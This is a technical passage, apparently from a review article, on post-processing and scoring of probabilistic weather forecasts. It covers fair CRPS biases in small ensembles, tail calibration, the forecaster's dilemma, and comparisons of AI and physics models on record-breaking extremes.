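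ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers in spring 2026. MicroEnsemble was not among them. It attributes its weaker forecasts to a problem with input data, a risk for any correction that depends on a daily supply of forecasts and observations. In September 2026 MicroEnsemble was one of three teams on the programme for the first year's awards, according to ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026).

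### What the skill scores can establish

A team in a real-time contest cannot tune its model to the test period, because the weather hasn't happened yet. In the tests on past years, PBC used only data available on each forecast date and refitted its corrections daily, but its designers already knew how those years had turned out. The contest results therefore strengthen the case for PBC. However, they cover only 26 weeks in two seasons, and slow influences such as El Niño make neighbouring weeks alike, so there are fewer than 26 independent tests. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) notes that forecasts did particularly well during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, so skill may be lower in other years.

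A forecast can show some positive skill without any information about the coming weather. If more than a fifth of past weeks at a place were completely dry, the lowest rain threshold is 0 mm and no total can fall below it. The climatology forecast in Guan and colleagues' definition of the RPSS still gives this impossible outcome a 20% chance. A forecast that gives it zero chance and otherwise copies climatology scores about 0.06 there. The scoring excludes only places where even the highest threshold is 0 mm. This may explain part of the gain from using observed thresholds for rain, in LPM as well as PBC, but probably not all of it, since PBC improved rain forecasts almost everywhere.

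Warming has a similar effect on temperature scores. If the five bins based on the past 20 years now have true probabilities of 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28%, a forecaster who knows only these probabilities scores 0.05. Comparing two systems' scores is therefore more informative than measuring how far either is above zero.

Like the CRPS, the RPSS cannot show that a forecast is calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives a warm week a 40% chance half the time and a 60% chance the other half, and warm weeks occur at exactly those rates. Another forecaster gives 30% and 70%, but warm weeks occur 37.5% and 62.5% of the time. Both have a skill score of 0.04, although the second is overconfident. Guan and colleagues show that PBC brings the average probability in each bin closer to the observed frequency, but a climatological forecast can pass that test too. Averaging two corrections can add spread, so a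 full calibration test would check the final forecasts at each probability level.

### What bin probabilities leave out

PBC's standard output is four probabilities for each place, week and variable. In the rainfall example, the wettest bin has a 24% chance, but it covers totals of both 36 mm and 200 mm. The forecast also does not distinguish seven days of drizzle from one violent storm. Because PBC corrects each grid point separately, it gives no joint probabilities for neighbouring places.

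The original members still contain scenarios, and a forecaster could weight them unequally so that the total weight in each rainfall bin matches PBC's probability for that bin. But weights that match at one grid point will generally not match at the next. Ensemble copula coupling could link the grid points, but it needs rainfall amounts, so the forecaster would first have to assume how the probability is distributed within each bin, including the wettest, which has no upper limit.

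## How the training score can reward the wrong spread

Most of the methods described so far learn by minimising the CRPS or another proper score on past forecasts. In practice, the forecast with the best score can have a spread that is too narrow or too wide, even though a proper score is lowest on average for the true distribution. This may be because the model cannot represent the true distribution, or because the score is misleading for a small ensemble whose members depend on one another.

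### When the model cannot represent the truth

According to Wessel and colleagues, minimising a strictly proper score recovers the true distribution only if the model can produce that distribution and there is enough training data to find it. When both conditions hold, every strictly proper score leads to the same forecast. If the model can't produce the true distribution, training finds the best-scoring distribution it can produce, which depends on the score used. That distribution may not be calibrated, because a proper score combines calibration and information in a single number, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

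This trade can be large. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the observation has mean μ and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a forecaster knows μ but always issues a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 59% of the observations, yet the average CRPS is 0.61, much better than the 0.78 of the calibrated climatological forecast, so anyone choosing between the two by CRPS would pick the overconfident one.

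Two proper scores can also disagree about the best spread. Suppose the error of a temperature forecast has a standard deviation of 1 °C on nine days out of ten and 3 °C on the tenth, and nothing in the inputs identifies the bad days. The true distribution then has a narrow centre and heavy tails, which no normal distribution can match. With unlimited data, the two usual ways to fit a normal distribution give:

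| Fitting method | Standard deviation (°C) | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.34 | 59% | 93% |
| Minimum CRPS | 1.12 | 52% | 89% |

Maximum likelihood penalises large errors more heavily than the CRPS does, so it widens the whole distribution to allow for them. Minimising the CRPS fits the centre better but leaves too little probability in the tails. More data would not fix either problem.

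Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, found the same pattern when they applied a version of EMOS with a normal distribution to ECMWF temperature forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe. At an Alpine station, the 90% intervals covered too many observations at some lead times when the model was fitted by maximum likelihood and too few when it was fitted by CRPS. They then switched to Student's t distribution, which has an extra parameter for the weight of the tails. The two fits became almost identical, and at 24 hours both had nearly flat PIT histograms. Over all stations and lead times, Student's t had a better CRPS than the normal distribution in 80% of cases when both were fitted by CRPS.

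Gebetsberger and colleagues also simulated observations from a known distribution. When the model assumed the right distribution family, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and maximum likelihood was slightly more precise. The two fits still disagreed even with 50,000 cases when the family was wrong. They therefore treat a gap between the fits as a sign that the distribution family is wrong. The check only requires fitting the same model twice.

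Even with the right centre and shape, too much and too little spread do not cost the same. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that a forecast that is too wide by some factor always has a worse expected CRPS than one that is too narrow by the same factor. Their proof starts from the amount by which the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum:

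excess = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz

Here F is the forecast distribution and G is the true one. Swapping F and G leaves the excess unchanged, and doubling both widths doubles it. A forecast of width 2 for a truth of width 1 therefore has the same excess as a forecast of width 1 for a truth of width 2. Halving both widths in the second case gives a forecast of width ½ for a truth of width 1, with half the excess. So a forecast with twice the true spread has exactly twice the excess of one with half the true spread.

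For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected CRPS is 0.564 with the right spread, 0.610 with half the spread and 0.656 with double the spread, so it penalises doubling the spread more than halving it. For normal distributions, the logarithmic score, which maximum likelihood minimises, penalises halving the spread more.

Buchweitz and colleagues checked this on summer maximum temperatures from 30 climate models, after removing each model's bias. When they replaced distributions that were too wide with ones too narrow by the same factor, the average excess CRPS fell for all 30 models. The logarithmic measure improved for all 30 when they did the reverse, replacing distributions that were too narrow with ones too wide by the same factor. A weather centre that uses the CRPS to choose among imperfect models will therefore tend to choose those with too little spread.

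### Scoring a small ensemble

A further problem arises when the score comes from a handful of members instead of a full distribution. The ordinary CRPS gives credit for spread by averaging the distance over all M² pairs of members. These include M pairs that match a member with itself, at a distance of zero, so the average understates the spread of the distribution that the members came from. The fair CRPS, also called the adjusted CRPS, corrects for this:

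fair CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

In the five-member example, the ordinary CRPS was 2.0 − 20/50 = 1.6 °C. The fair CRPS is 2.0 − 20/40 = 1.5 °C.

The difference between the ordinary and fair CRPS matters most in training. Suppose a network draws independent members from a normal distribution and must learn the standard deviation, whose true value is 1. If it trains on two members at a time, the ordinary CRPS is lowest on average at a standard deviation of 0.38. With ten members it is lowest at 0.83, and with 50 at 0.96. The fair CRPS is lowest at 1 for any number of members. According to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), the fair CRPS works for members from any continuous distribution. The paper also derives a similar correction for the logarithmic score, but that correction is exact only for normally distributed members.

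With the fair score, a centre can train on very small ensembles and use less computing. Lang and colleagues trained the 30 km version of AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, with two members, and a coarser version with four. But if every member except one equals the observation, the score stays the same however far off the remaining member is.

*DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which presents an AI model of the ocean and sea ice, derives a larger blind spot for ensembles of two members. The fair CRPS is zero whenever the observation lies between the two members, however far apart they are. For an observation of 10 °C, members at 9 and 11 °C score zero, and so do members at −10 and 30 °C. If both members are on the same side of the observation, the score is the distance from the observation to the nearer member, and the position of the other does not matter.

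Lang and colleagues therefore train on an "almost fair" CRPS, which is 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS. It gives the members at −10 and 30 °C a penalty of 0.5 °C, enough to pull them together during training. In the example of the network that learns a standard deviation from pairs, the mixture lowers the best value only slightly, to 0.95. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score* (2025) uses the same mixture to train a newer version of AIFS-CRPS.

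### Members that depend on one another

The fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent draws once the starting state is known. AIFS-CRPS meets this condition in training because each member comes from a separate run of the network with its own random numbers. Giving two such members far too much spread would not improve their average score. The observation would sometimes fall between them, and the score would be zero, but about half the time both would land on the same side of it, usually far away, and the score would be poor.

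A post-processing method that adjusts the members together could move one member of every pair far down and the other far up, so that the observation always fell between them. The fair CRPS would then be zero every day, even though the forecast would be useless.

Roberts, a researcher at ECMWF, shows in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) that ordinary training can lead to a milder version of this. The simplest case is linear member-by-member correction:

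x′ₘ = a + bx̄ + c(xₘ − x̄)

Every corrected member depends on the ensemble mean x̄, which is computed from all the raw members, so the corrected members are no longer independent.

To measure the effect, Roberts applies this correction to an ensemble that needs none. Each day has a predictable signal with a variance of 1. Each member and the observation are that signal plus their own random noise, also with a variance of 1. The ensemble is therefore perfectly reliable, and its expected fair CRPS is 0.564 for any number of members.

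The coefficients that minimise the expected fair CRPS have exact formulas. The best a is 0, and the best b is M/(M + 1). It is below 1 because the mean of a few members still contains noise, and pulling it towards the long-run average reduces its error. For the spread, the best factor is

c = e × M/√((M − 1)(M − 2)), with e = √(1 + 1/(M + 1))

where e is the typical error of the corrected mean. With three members, b is 0.75, e is 1.12 and c is 2.37. The correction more than doubles every member's distance from the mean, although the spread was right to begin with.

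The table compares the results of minimising each score. The spread-error ratio is adjusted for ensemble size. The variance ratio is the total variance of the members over many days, divided by the variance of the observations. Both ratios should be 1. The last column, calculated from the same formulas, shows the CRPS that the coefficients would give in a very large ensemble, where sampling no longer affects the score.

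| Training members | Score minimised | Factor c | Spread-error ratio | Variance ratio | Fair CRPS | CRPS, very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 3 | Fair | 2.37 | 2.45 | 2.25 | 0.446 | 0.725 |
| 10 | Fair | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.556 | 0.573 |
| 50 | Fair | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.546 | 0.582 |
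| 10 | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.562 | 0.567 |
| 50 | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.564 | 0.564 |

With three members, the fair CRPS appears to improve by 21%, but using the same coefficients on a very large ensemble would make the CRPS 29% worse than with no correction. With ten members, an apparent gain of 1.5% becomes a loss of 1.6%.

The gain is false because the correction makes the members' departures from the signal negatively correlated. With three members, the correlation is −0.43, so when one member is well above the signal, the others tend to be below it. Two members are 2.68 apart on average, compared with 2.24 for independent draws from the same distribution. The fair CRPS rewards the extra distance as if it were real spread.

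In this linear case, the spread-error ratio depends only on the number of members:

spread-error ratio = √( M(M + 1)/((M − 1)(M − 2)) )

The best factor falls towards 1 as the ensemble grows. With two members, the denominator is zero and no best factor exists, because widening the ensemble always improves the score.

Minimising the ordinary CRPS leads to a different error, which the spread-error ratio does not reveal because it stays at 1. The total variance of the members is 31% too low with three members and 10% too low with ten. The correction pulls the ensemble mean towards the long-run average, and the spread around the mean does not grow enough to compensate. The corrected members therefore reach unusually warm or cold values less often than the real weather does.

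The same thing happens when the raw ensemble does need correction. If the members' noise has half the right standard deviation, the correct factor is 2. With ten members, minimising the fair CRPS gives a factor of 2.39, and minimising the ordinary CRPS gives 1.93.

The errors grow when the weather is harder to predict. If the signal's variance is a tenth of the noise's, minimising the fair CRPS leaves a reliable ten-member ensemble with 24% too much total variance, while minimising the ordinary CRPS leaves it with 17% too little. The problem is therefore most serious for forecasts several weeks ahead, where the signal is weak.

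Linear correction can choose coefficients that make the spread and the total variance match their targets, with an allowance for ensemble size, instead of minimising a score. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues fitted the linear method they compared with PoET this way, rather than by minimising the CRPS. That may be one reason its average spread stayed closer to its errors than PoET's did at short lead times. Fitting the linear method by CRPS on part of the data took about a thousand times as much computing and did not improve the scores.

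### The effect on a transformer

PoET, the transformer that corrects all members together, couples them in a similar way. Its attention layers update each member with a weighted sum of the members' departures from the ensemble mean. Roberts trained it on nine-member reforecasts from 1959 to 2017 to minimise the fair CRPS of weekly average temperature, for ECMWF forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Roberts trained one version on all nine members and another on three picked at random for each batch.

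On forecasts from 2021 to 2023, the spread-error ratio was about 1.2 for the nine-member version and 2.8 for the three-member version. The formula for the linear case gives 1.27 and 2.45, so it predicts the size of the problem fairly well even for a large network. The three-member version had a much lower fair CRPS than the nine-member version, although its spread and the error of its ensemble mean were about ten times as large as those of the raw forecasts.

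Testing on a larger ensemble can expose this problem, but testing on held-out years normally would not, because the fair CRPS is just as misleading there. Roberts applied the nine-member version of PoET to 100-member forecasts from 24 start dates between 2018 and 2023. To exclude the effect of bias correction, he also scored anomalies, which are departures from a system's own average for that time of year and lead time. With nine members, PoET seemed to improve the anomalies significantly in weeks two to six. With 100 members, the improvement disappeared and PoET's anomalies appeared worse than the raw ones.

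Twenty-four dates are a small sample, but the result is what the theory predicts. PoET's bias corrections, which were largest over land, did carry over to the 100-member ensemble. They accounted for most of its total improvement, so the network was still useful for correcting the mean.

These results cast doubt on the conclusion of Ben Bouallègue and colleagues that PoET can train on 11 members and still calibrate 51. However, their version used a different loss, which for temperature treated the members as a normal distribution and used the exact CRPS formula, so its spread could be off by a different amount. Large ensembles are common in practice. For example, Guan and colleagues applied PoET to 100 ECMWF members in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*.

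### Correcting each member on its own

Roberts proposes a version of PoET, called a trajectory transformer, that removes the dependence. It keeps PoET's convolutions and attention calculation but applies attention across lead times instead of across members. The network can use weeks one to six of member 5 to correct week three of that member, but not any other member. It also takes lead time as an input because the order of the weeks matters, unlike the order of the members.

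Training still uses the fair CRPS to compare the members as a group with the observation. But the network corrects each member without information from the others, so members that were independent before the correction remain independent after it, and the score is fair again.

The versions trained on three and nine members performed almost identically. The change in the global fair CRPS was about the same for nine-member and 100-member forecasts. After correction, the spread-error and variance ratios of the anomalies were close to 1. Attention across lead times lets the network learn how an error in one week relates to errors in later weeks. The original PoET cannot do this because it corrects each lead time separately.

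The main drawback is that the network corrects each member without access to the others. Suppose one member is 3 °C warmer than normal in week three. If all the members are equally warm, the correction should keep most of that warmth. If the others are near normal and the ensemble has too little spread, the correction should move the warm member further from the rest. A network that processes one member at a time cannot directly distinguish these cases, so it must estimate the right spread from patterns in that member's own weather.

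In the test, most of the benefit came from removing bias. The anomalies improved little, and in week one they were slightly worse than the raw ones, probably because the network overfitted the training data. Training also took more memory because the program loaded all members and lead times together, so Roberts had to cut the batch size from 64 to 16. Making a forecast may need less memory, because each member can go through the network separately. He presents the design as a proof of concept, not ready for operational use.

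A centre could also deal with the problem by training on a large ensemble, if the dependence between members fades as the ensemble grows, as it does with linear correction. This would require many more reforecasts. Another option is to add terms to the loss that penalise a wrong spread or total variance. A new score that is fair to dependent members would be a more general solution, but nobody knows whether one exists for methods like PoET.

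A network can also use the whole ensemble and return a distribution, like the DRN. Its loss is then the exact CRPS of that distribution, so there are no output members whose distances could distort the score. Changing from 11 to 51 input members can still affect calibration, however. Generative networks like the one by Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in a similar way. They draw each new scenario independently, so a fair score remains valid, but the scenarios no longer correspond to individual raw members.

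### Penalising wide intervals

Post-processing usually widens the forecast, because raw ensembles have too little spread. Baran and Mihalina tried to recover some of the lost sharpness by changing the loss:

loss = CRPS + 0.006 × interval width

One argument for penalizing the width of the forecast's prediction interval is that training can settle on a poor solution, in which a wide distribution makes up for a badly placed mean. The penalty might force the network to place the mean better. It applies to the central 96.2% interval, the usual target for a 51-member ensemble.

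They tested this on temperature forecasts for 122 European stations, with networks that return a normal distribution. The networks trained on 2017 and made forecasts for 2018. Five setups differed in their inputs and in how they divided the data:

| Network | Width, without → with penalty (°C) | Coverage, without → with penalty | CRPS, without → with penalty (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all stations, basic | 6.98 → 6.11 | 93.6% → 91.4% | 1.020 → 0.993 |
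| One for all stations, with station data | 6.61 → 5.96 | 94.4% → 92.2% | 0.949 → 0.943 |
| One per lead time | 6.63 → 6.09 | 94.1% → 92.2% | 0.965 → 0.964 |
| Retrained daily on the last 40 days | 7.87 → 7.08 | 96.2% → 94.5% | 1.009 → 1.004 |
| One per station | 6.56 → 6.00 | 93.6% → 91.7% | 0.957 → 0.956 |

The intervals became 8 to 12% narrower and the CRPS improved slightly in every case. Baran and Mihalina conclude that the penalty makes forecasts much sharper but slightly reduces coverage. The means also moved by 0.10 to 0.25 °C on average, presumably towards the observations.

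Most of this would happen even if the means did not improve. The penalty makes the loss improper. A forecaster who knows that the true distribution is normal would minimize the expected loss by issuing a standard deviation 8% too small. Coverage would then fall from 96.2% to 94.2%, while the CRPS would get only 0.2% worse. The observed changes in width and coverage are close to these figures. The CRPS changes so little because it is nearly flat around its minimum.

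There is limited evidence that the means improved. The root-mean-square error of the mean fell by 2.8% in the network retrained every day, but by less than 0.3% in the other four setups. CRPS improved by 2.6% in the basic network and by at most 0.6% in each of the others. If the original forecasts had been calibrated, a change in spread alone would not normally explain a 2.6% gain.

Four of the five networks already had too little coverage before the penalty, so narrower intervals moved them further from the target. For the second network in the table, the share of observations outside the interval rose from 5.6% to 7.8%, about twice the 3.8% that the forecast implied.

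## Forecasts of extreme weather

Extreme weather happens on so few days that it hardly affects an average score or a PIT histogram. A forecast can therefore be well calibrated overall but badly wrong about extremes.

### How errors in the tail stay hidden

Suppose half of all days are windy and half are calm. On windy days the forecasts are too low, so the chance of a PIT value below u is u² instead of u. On calm days they are too high, and the chance is 1 − (1 − u)². Averaged over all days, the chance is exactly u, so the PIT histogram is flat.

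Suppose the forecast gives a 10% chance of wind above 20 m/s on every windy day and no chance on calm days. The wind stays below 20 m/s when the PIT value is below 0.9, which happens on 0.9² = 81% of windy days. It exceeds 20 m/s on the other 19%, nearly twice as often as forecast.

The histogram doesn't show this because a PIT value measures how high the observation was relative to that day's forecast, not how strong the wind was. A light breeze can have a value of 0.99 if the forecast was for still air.

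Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose a separate check for extremes. A forecast is tail calibrated above a high threshold t if it meets two conditions. The first is that observations exceed t as often as forecast, on average. The second applies only to the cases where the observation y exceeds t. In those cases, the conditional PIT,

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

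should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first condition concerns how often extremes occur, and the second how severe they are. The usual summary of the first is the occurrence ratio, the observed number of exceedances divided by the number forecast. In the windy-day example it is 1.9.

If a forecast gives a 10% chance of wind above 20 m/s and a 2% chance of wind above 25 m/s, an observed wind of 25 m/s has a conditional PIT of 0.8, because four fifths of the forecast probability above 20 m/s lies below 25 m/s. In the windy-day example, 49% of the conditional PIT values are below 0.5, so the second condition almost holds and only checking the first reveals the fault.

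The reverse can also happen, as in this variation on an example by Allen and colleagues. Rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm on half of all days and 20 mm on the other half. A forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide which distribution to issue. The average forecast probability of more than 40 mm is correct, at about 7%. But nearly all days with that much rain belong to the wetter half, and on half of those the forecaster has issued the drier distribution, whose tail falls off four times too fast. As a result, a third of the conditional PIT values lie above 0.9, compared with a tenth for a calibrated forecast.

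Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration does not imply skill. Average scores cannot replace a check of tail calibration. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail, and they show that using several scores together does not help.

### Three models that failed on strong winds

Wessel and colleagues tested three post-processing methods on three-day wind forecasts from the Met Office's global ensemble at 124 British stations. They trained on 21 months of data, tested on the following 15, and set the threshold at 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. All three methods minimised the CRPS and took the ensemble's mean, its standard deviation and the time of year as inputs.

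EMOS with a truncated normal distribution was close to calibrated overall, but its upper tail was too light. The distributional regression network (DRN) used the same distribution family, and Wessel and colleagues trained it 100 times from different random starts. All 100 networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from fairly good to very poor. A forecaster therefore couldn't use CRPS to identify the networks with better tail calibration.

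The third method, a generative network, assumed no distribution family and drew 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast. Despite this flexibility, all 100 trained versions were miscalibrated in the tail, probably because so few training cases lie above the threshold that errors in the tail hardly change the CRPS.

### Changing what the network minimises

Because minimising a proper score does not guarantee calibration, Wessel and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

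loss = CRPS + γ × extra term

The weight γ sets how much the extra term matters. They tried three such terms.

The threshold-weighted CRPS applies the CRPS integral only to values above the threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

With γ = 5, errors in the forecast probabilities above 12.5 m/s count six times as much as errors below it.

The second term, a miscalibration penalty based on Wilks (2018), is the average distance between the sorted PIT values of the n training cases and the evenly spaced values 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The third, a tail-miscalibration penalty, is computed in the same way from the conditional PIT values multiplied by the occurrence ratio, so it covers both conditions. Neither penalty is a proper score, but in a large sample both are close to zero for the true distribution. Therefore, unlike the interval-width penalty in the previous section, they do not push a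 model away from the true distribution if the model can represent it.

The table shows the results on the test data with γ = 5, compared with training on the CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Extra term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09% | −14% | +45% |
| EMOS | Miscalibration | −0.28% | +17% | −10% |
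| EMOS | Tail miscalibration | −4.77% | −187% | +65% |
| DRN | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +10% | +49% |
| DRN | Miscalibration | −0.12% | +41% | −59% |
| DRN | Tail miscalibration | −0.12% | −16% | +2% |
| Generative | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +1% | +49% |
| Generative | Miscalibration | −0.02% | +15% | +33% |
| Generative | Tail miscalibration | −0.98% | −42% | +57% |

The tail penalty improved EMOS most in the tail but did the most harm in ordinary weather, where the forecasts became too wide. EMOS's truncated normal has only two parameters, so making its tail heavier also widens its centre. The 187% increase in overall miscalibration is relative to a very small starting value, and in absolute terms the gain in the tail was larger than the loss elsewhere.

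For the DRN, the tail penalty helped the networks with the worst tails and slightly harmed those whose tails were already good, so the average barely changed but the 100 networks became more alike. The ordinary miscalibration penalty made the DRN's tail much worse, so training for a flat PIT histogram can worsen forecasts of extremes.

The threshold-weighted CRPS appears to offer the best trade-off, removing nearly half of the tail miscalibration from every model with almost no increase in CRPS. However, the three terms are on different scales, so the same γ does not give them equal emphasis. The 12.5 m/s threshold is also a strong breeze rather than a damaging storm, and the data contained too few stronger winds to test a much higher one.

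### Why judging only the extreme days rewards exaggeration

Evaluating forecasts of extremes by averaging the errors on only the days when an extreme occurred favours forecasters who exaggerate. This method can seem natural because people usually ask how good a forecast was after something has gone wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday.

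*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with a simulation in which each observation is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part. The exaggerating forecaster knows it too but always adds 2.5 times the standard deviation of the observations.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of observations | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
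|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Exaggerating | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The exaggerating forecaster scores better than the ideal one on the extreme cases alone. When the observation is 2, the predictable part is only 0.67 on average, and the rest is chance. The ideal forecast is therefore centred 1.33 too low on average, and the exaggerated one 1.17 too high. A forecaster who expects to be judged only on extremes does best by forecasting every day as if an extreme were certain, because false alarms don't affect the score.

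This distortion is greatest when predictability is low, as at long lead times. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids it by including every day, so probability placed above the threshold is penalized whenever the threshold is not reached. Selecting cases by the forecast, for example all days when the forecast probability was above 30%, is also safe.

The conditional PIT also uses only days when an extreme occurred, but an ideal forecast still passes because the test compares the observation with only the part of the forecast above the threshold. The test cannot detect an exaggerated chance of reaching the threshold, but the first condition of tail calibration can. In the simulation, the exaggerating forecaster gives an average chance of 81% to an event that happens 5% of the time. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only the unevenness of the conditional PIT values, those values became more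 even, but every other measure became much worse.

### Recalibrating one range of values at a time

A forecaster can also correct the tail after training. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide the possible values into ranges, such as wind speeds below and above 20 m/s. They group past cases by the range the observation fell in and compute the conditional PIT values for each group. They then use isotonic regression to find the increasing curve that makes those values uniform. Applying this curve to new forecasts corrects the shape of the distribution within the range.

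The next step corrects the probability of each range by multiplying it by a fixed constant, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The constants are chosen so that the average probability of each range matches its past frequency. With constants of 1 and 2, for example, a forecast of 90% below 20 m/s and 10% above it becomes 0.9/1.1 = 82% and 0.2/1.1 = 18%.

The first step selects cases by outcome, but this does not exaggerate the probability of an extreme because the step changes only the shape of the distribution within a range. The second step uses all cases, including those in which the extreme did not occur, and is needed to correct probabilities that were already exaggerated.

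Wessel and Allen have not yet tested the method on weather. Their main application was German electricity prices, where the rare event is a negative price, which occurred in 1.9% of hours. They refitted the corrections every week on the last 182 days of forecasts from a neural network:

| Forecast | CRPS (€/MWh) | Overall calibration error | Calibration error for negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
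| No recalibration | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.061 |
| Ordinary recalibration of the PIT | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.064 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |

The calibration error for negative prices fell by more than 90%, while the CRPS became about 2% worse. Ordinary recalibration did not help with negative prices, because the overall PIT values were already almost uniform.

The method guarantees calibration only on average, and only on the data used to fit it. It applies the same constants and curves to every forecast, so it cannot be used to identify the days when the forecast chance of an extreme was too low. Daily weather forecasts also provide less data than hourly prices. Six months of forecasts at one station would include about four days above a threshold exceeded 2% of the time, so a forecaster would have to pool data from many stations or years.

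### Two studies of record-breaking weather

In 2026, two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether AI or physics-based models are better at forecasting records. Both define a record as a value more extreme than any in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. The later study also matches the hour of the day.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three deterministic AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES in ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded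 that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble, and *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the team has begun testing this.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two AI ensembles on record heat and found them better than ECMWF's physics ensemble, the IFS. The two studies differ in almost every choice:

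| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel, Spuler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, one forecast each | GenCast and FGN ensembles |
| Physics model | HRES, one forecast | IFS ensemble, 50 members |
| Records | Heat, cold and wind, 2018 and 2020 | Heat, 2022 |
| Reference data | ERA5 for AI, ECMWF's operational analysis for HRES; also a common reference | ECMWF's operational analysis; also ERA5 and stations |
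| Main scores | Error on observed records | Brier score and threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases |
| Post-processing | None | EMOS, for the physics ensemble only |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and 1 or 0, depending on whether it happened. For record heat three days ahead, the results were:

| Forecast | Brier score, improvement on raw IFS | Occurrence ratio | Records above every member, 12 hours to 5 days ahead |
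|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| IFS with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

EMOS missed as few records as the AI ensembles, but it did so by forecasting too many, as records happened only 72% as often as it predicted. The last column includes only cases when a record occurred, so overforecasting improves the results there but not the Brier score. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues attribute the overforecasting to the normal distribution's tail being too heavy. Their fitting method may also have contributed, because it matched the variance to squared errors instead of minimising the CRPS. Ensemble size also matters, as the 7,424-member AI ensemble in *Huge ensembles* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2025) left fewer observations outside its range than smaller ensembles do.

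### How far the two studies conflict

The two results are compatible because a single AI forecast can predict records poorly while an AI ensemble predicts them well. The deterministic AI models forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes. If the temperature has a 20% chance of breaking the record, an accurate average will usually be below the record, but about a fifth of the members of a good ensemble will exceed it.

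The choice of score also matters. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three deterministic AI models on the same records in 2022, using one set of reference data. Two of the four were also involved in the earlier disputes over method, Zhang as lead author of the record study and Lerch of *Forecaster's Dilemma*. For heat records, they found:

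| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally had the smallest squared error on observed records, as Zhang and colleagues had found. But on a threshold-weighted squared error that included false alarms, HRES was worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their miscalibration and found that the models had similar amounts of information about records, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. Most of the difference was miscalibration, which post-processing can correct.

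However, the fact that AI models forecast averages does not fully explain the earlier result. If HRES were a random draw from the distribution whose mean the AI model forecasts, its expected squared error would exceed the AI model's by the variance of that distribution, even on records. The HRES forecasts must therefore have contained more information about these events or been biased towards extremes, or the AI forecasts must have fallen short of the true mean. For heat, HRES was biased towards extremes, with 1.52 forecast records for each observed one. For cold and wind, it forecast about the right number of records, so poor extrapolation by the AI models remains a possible explanation there.

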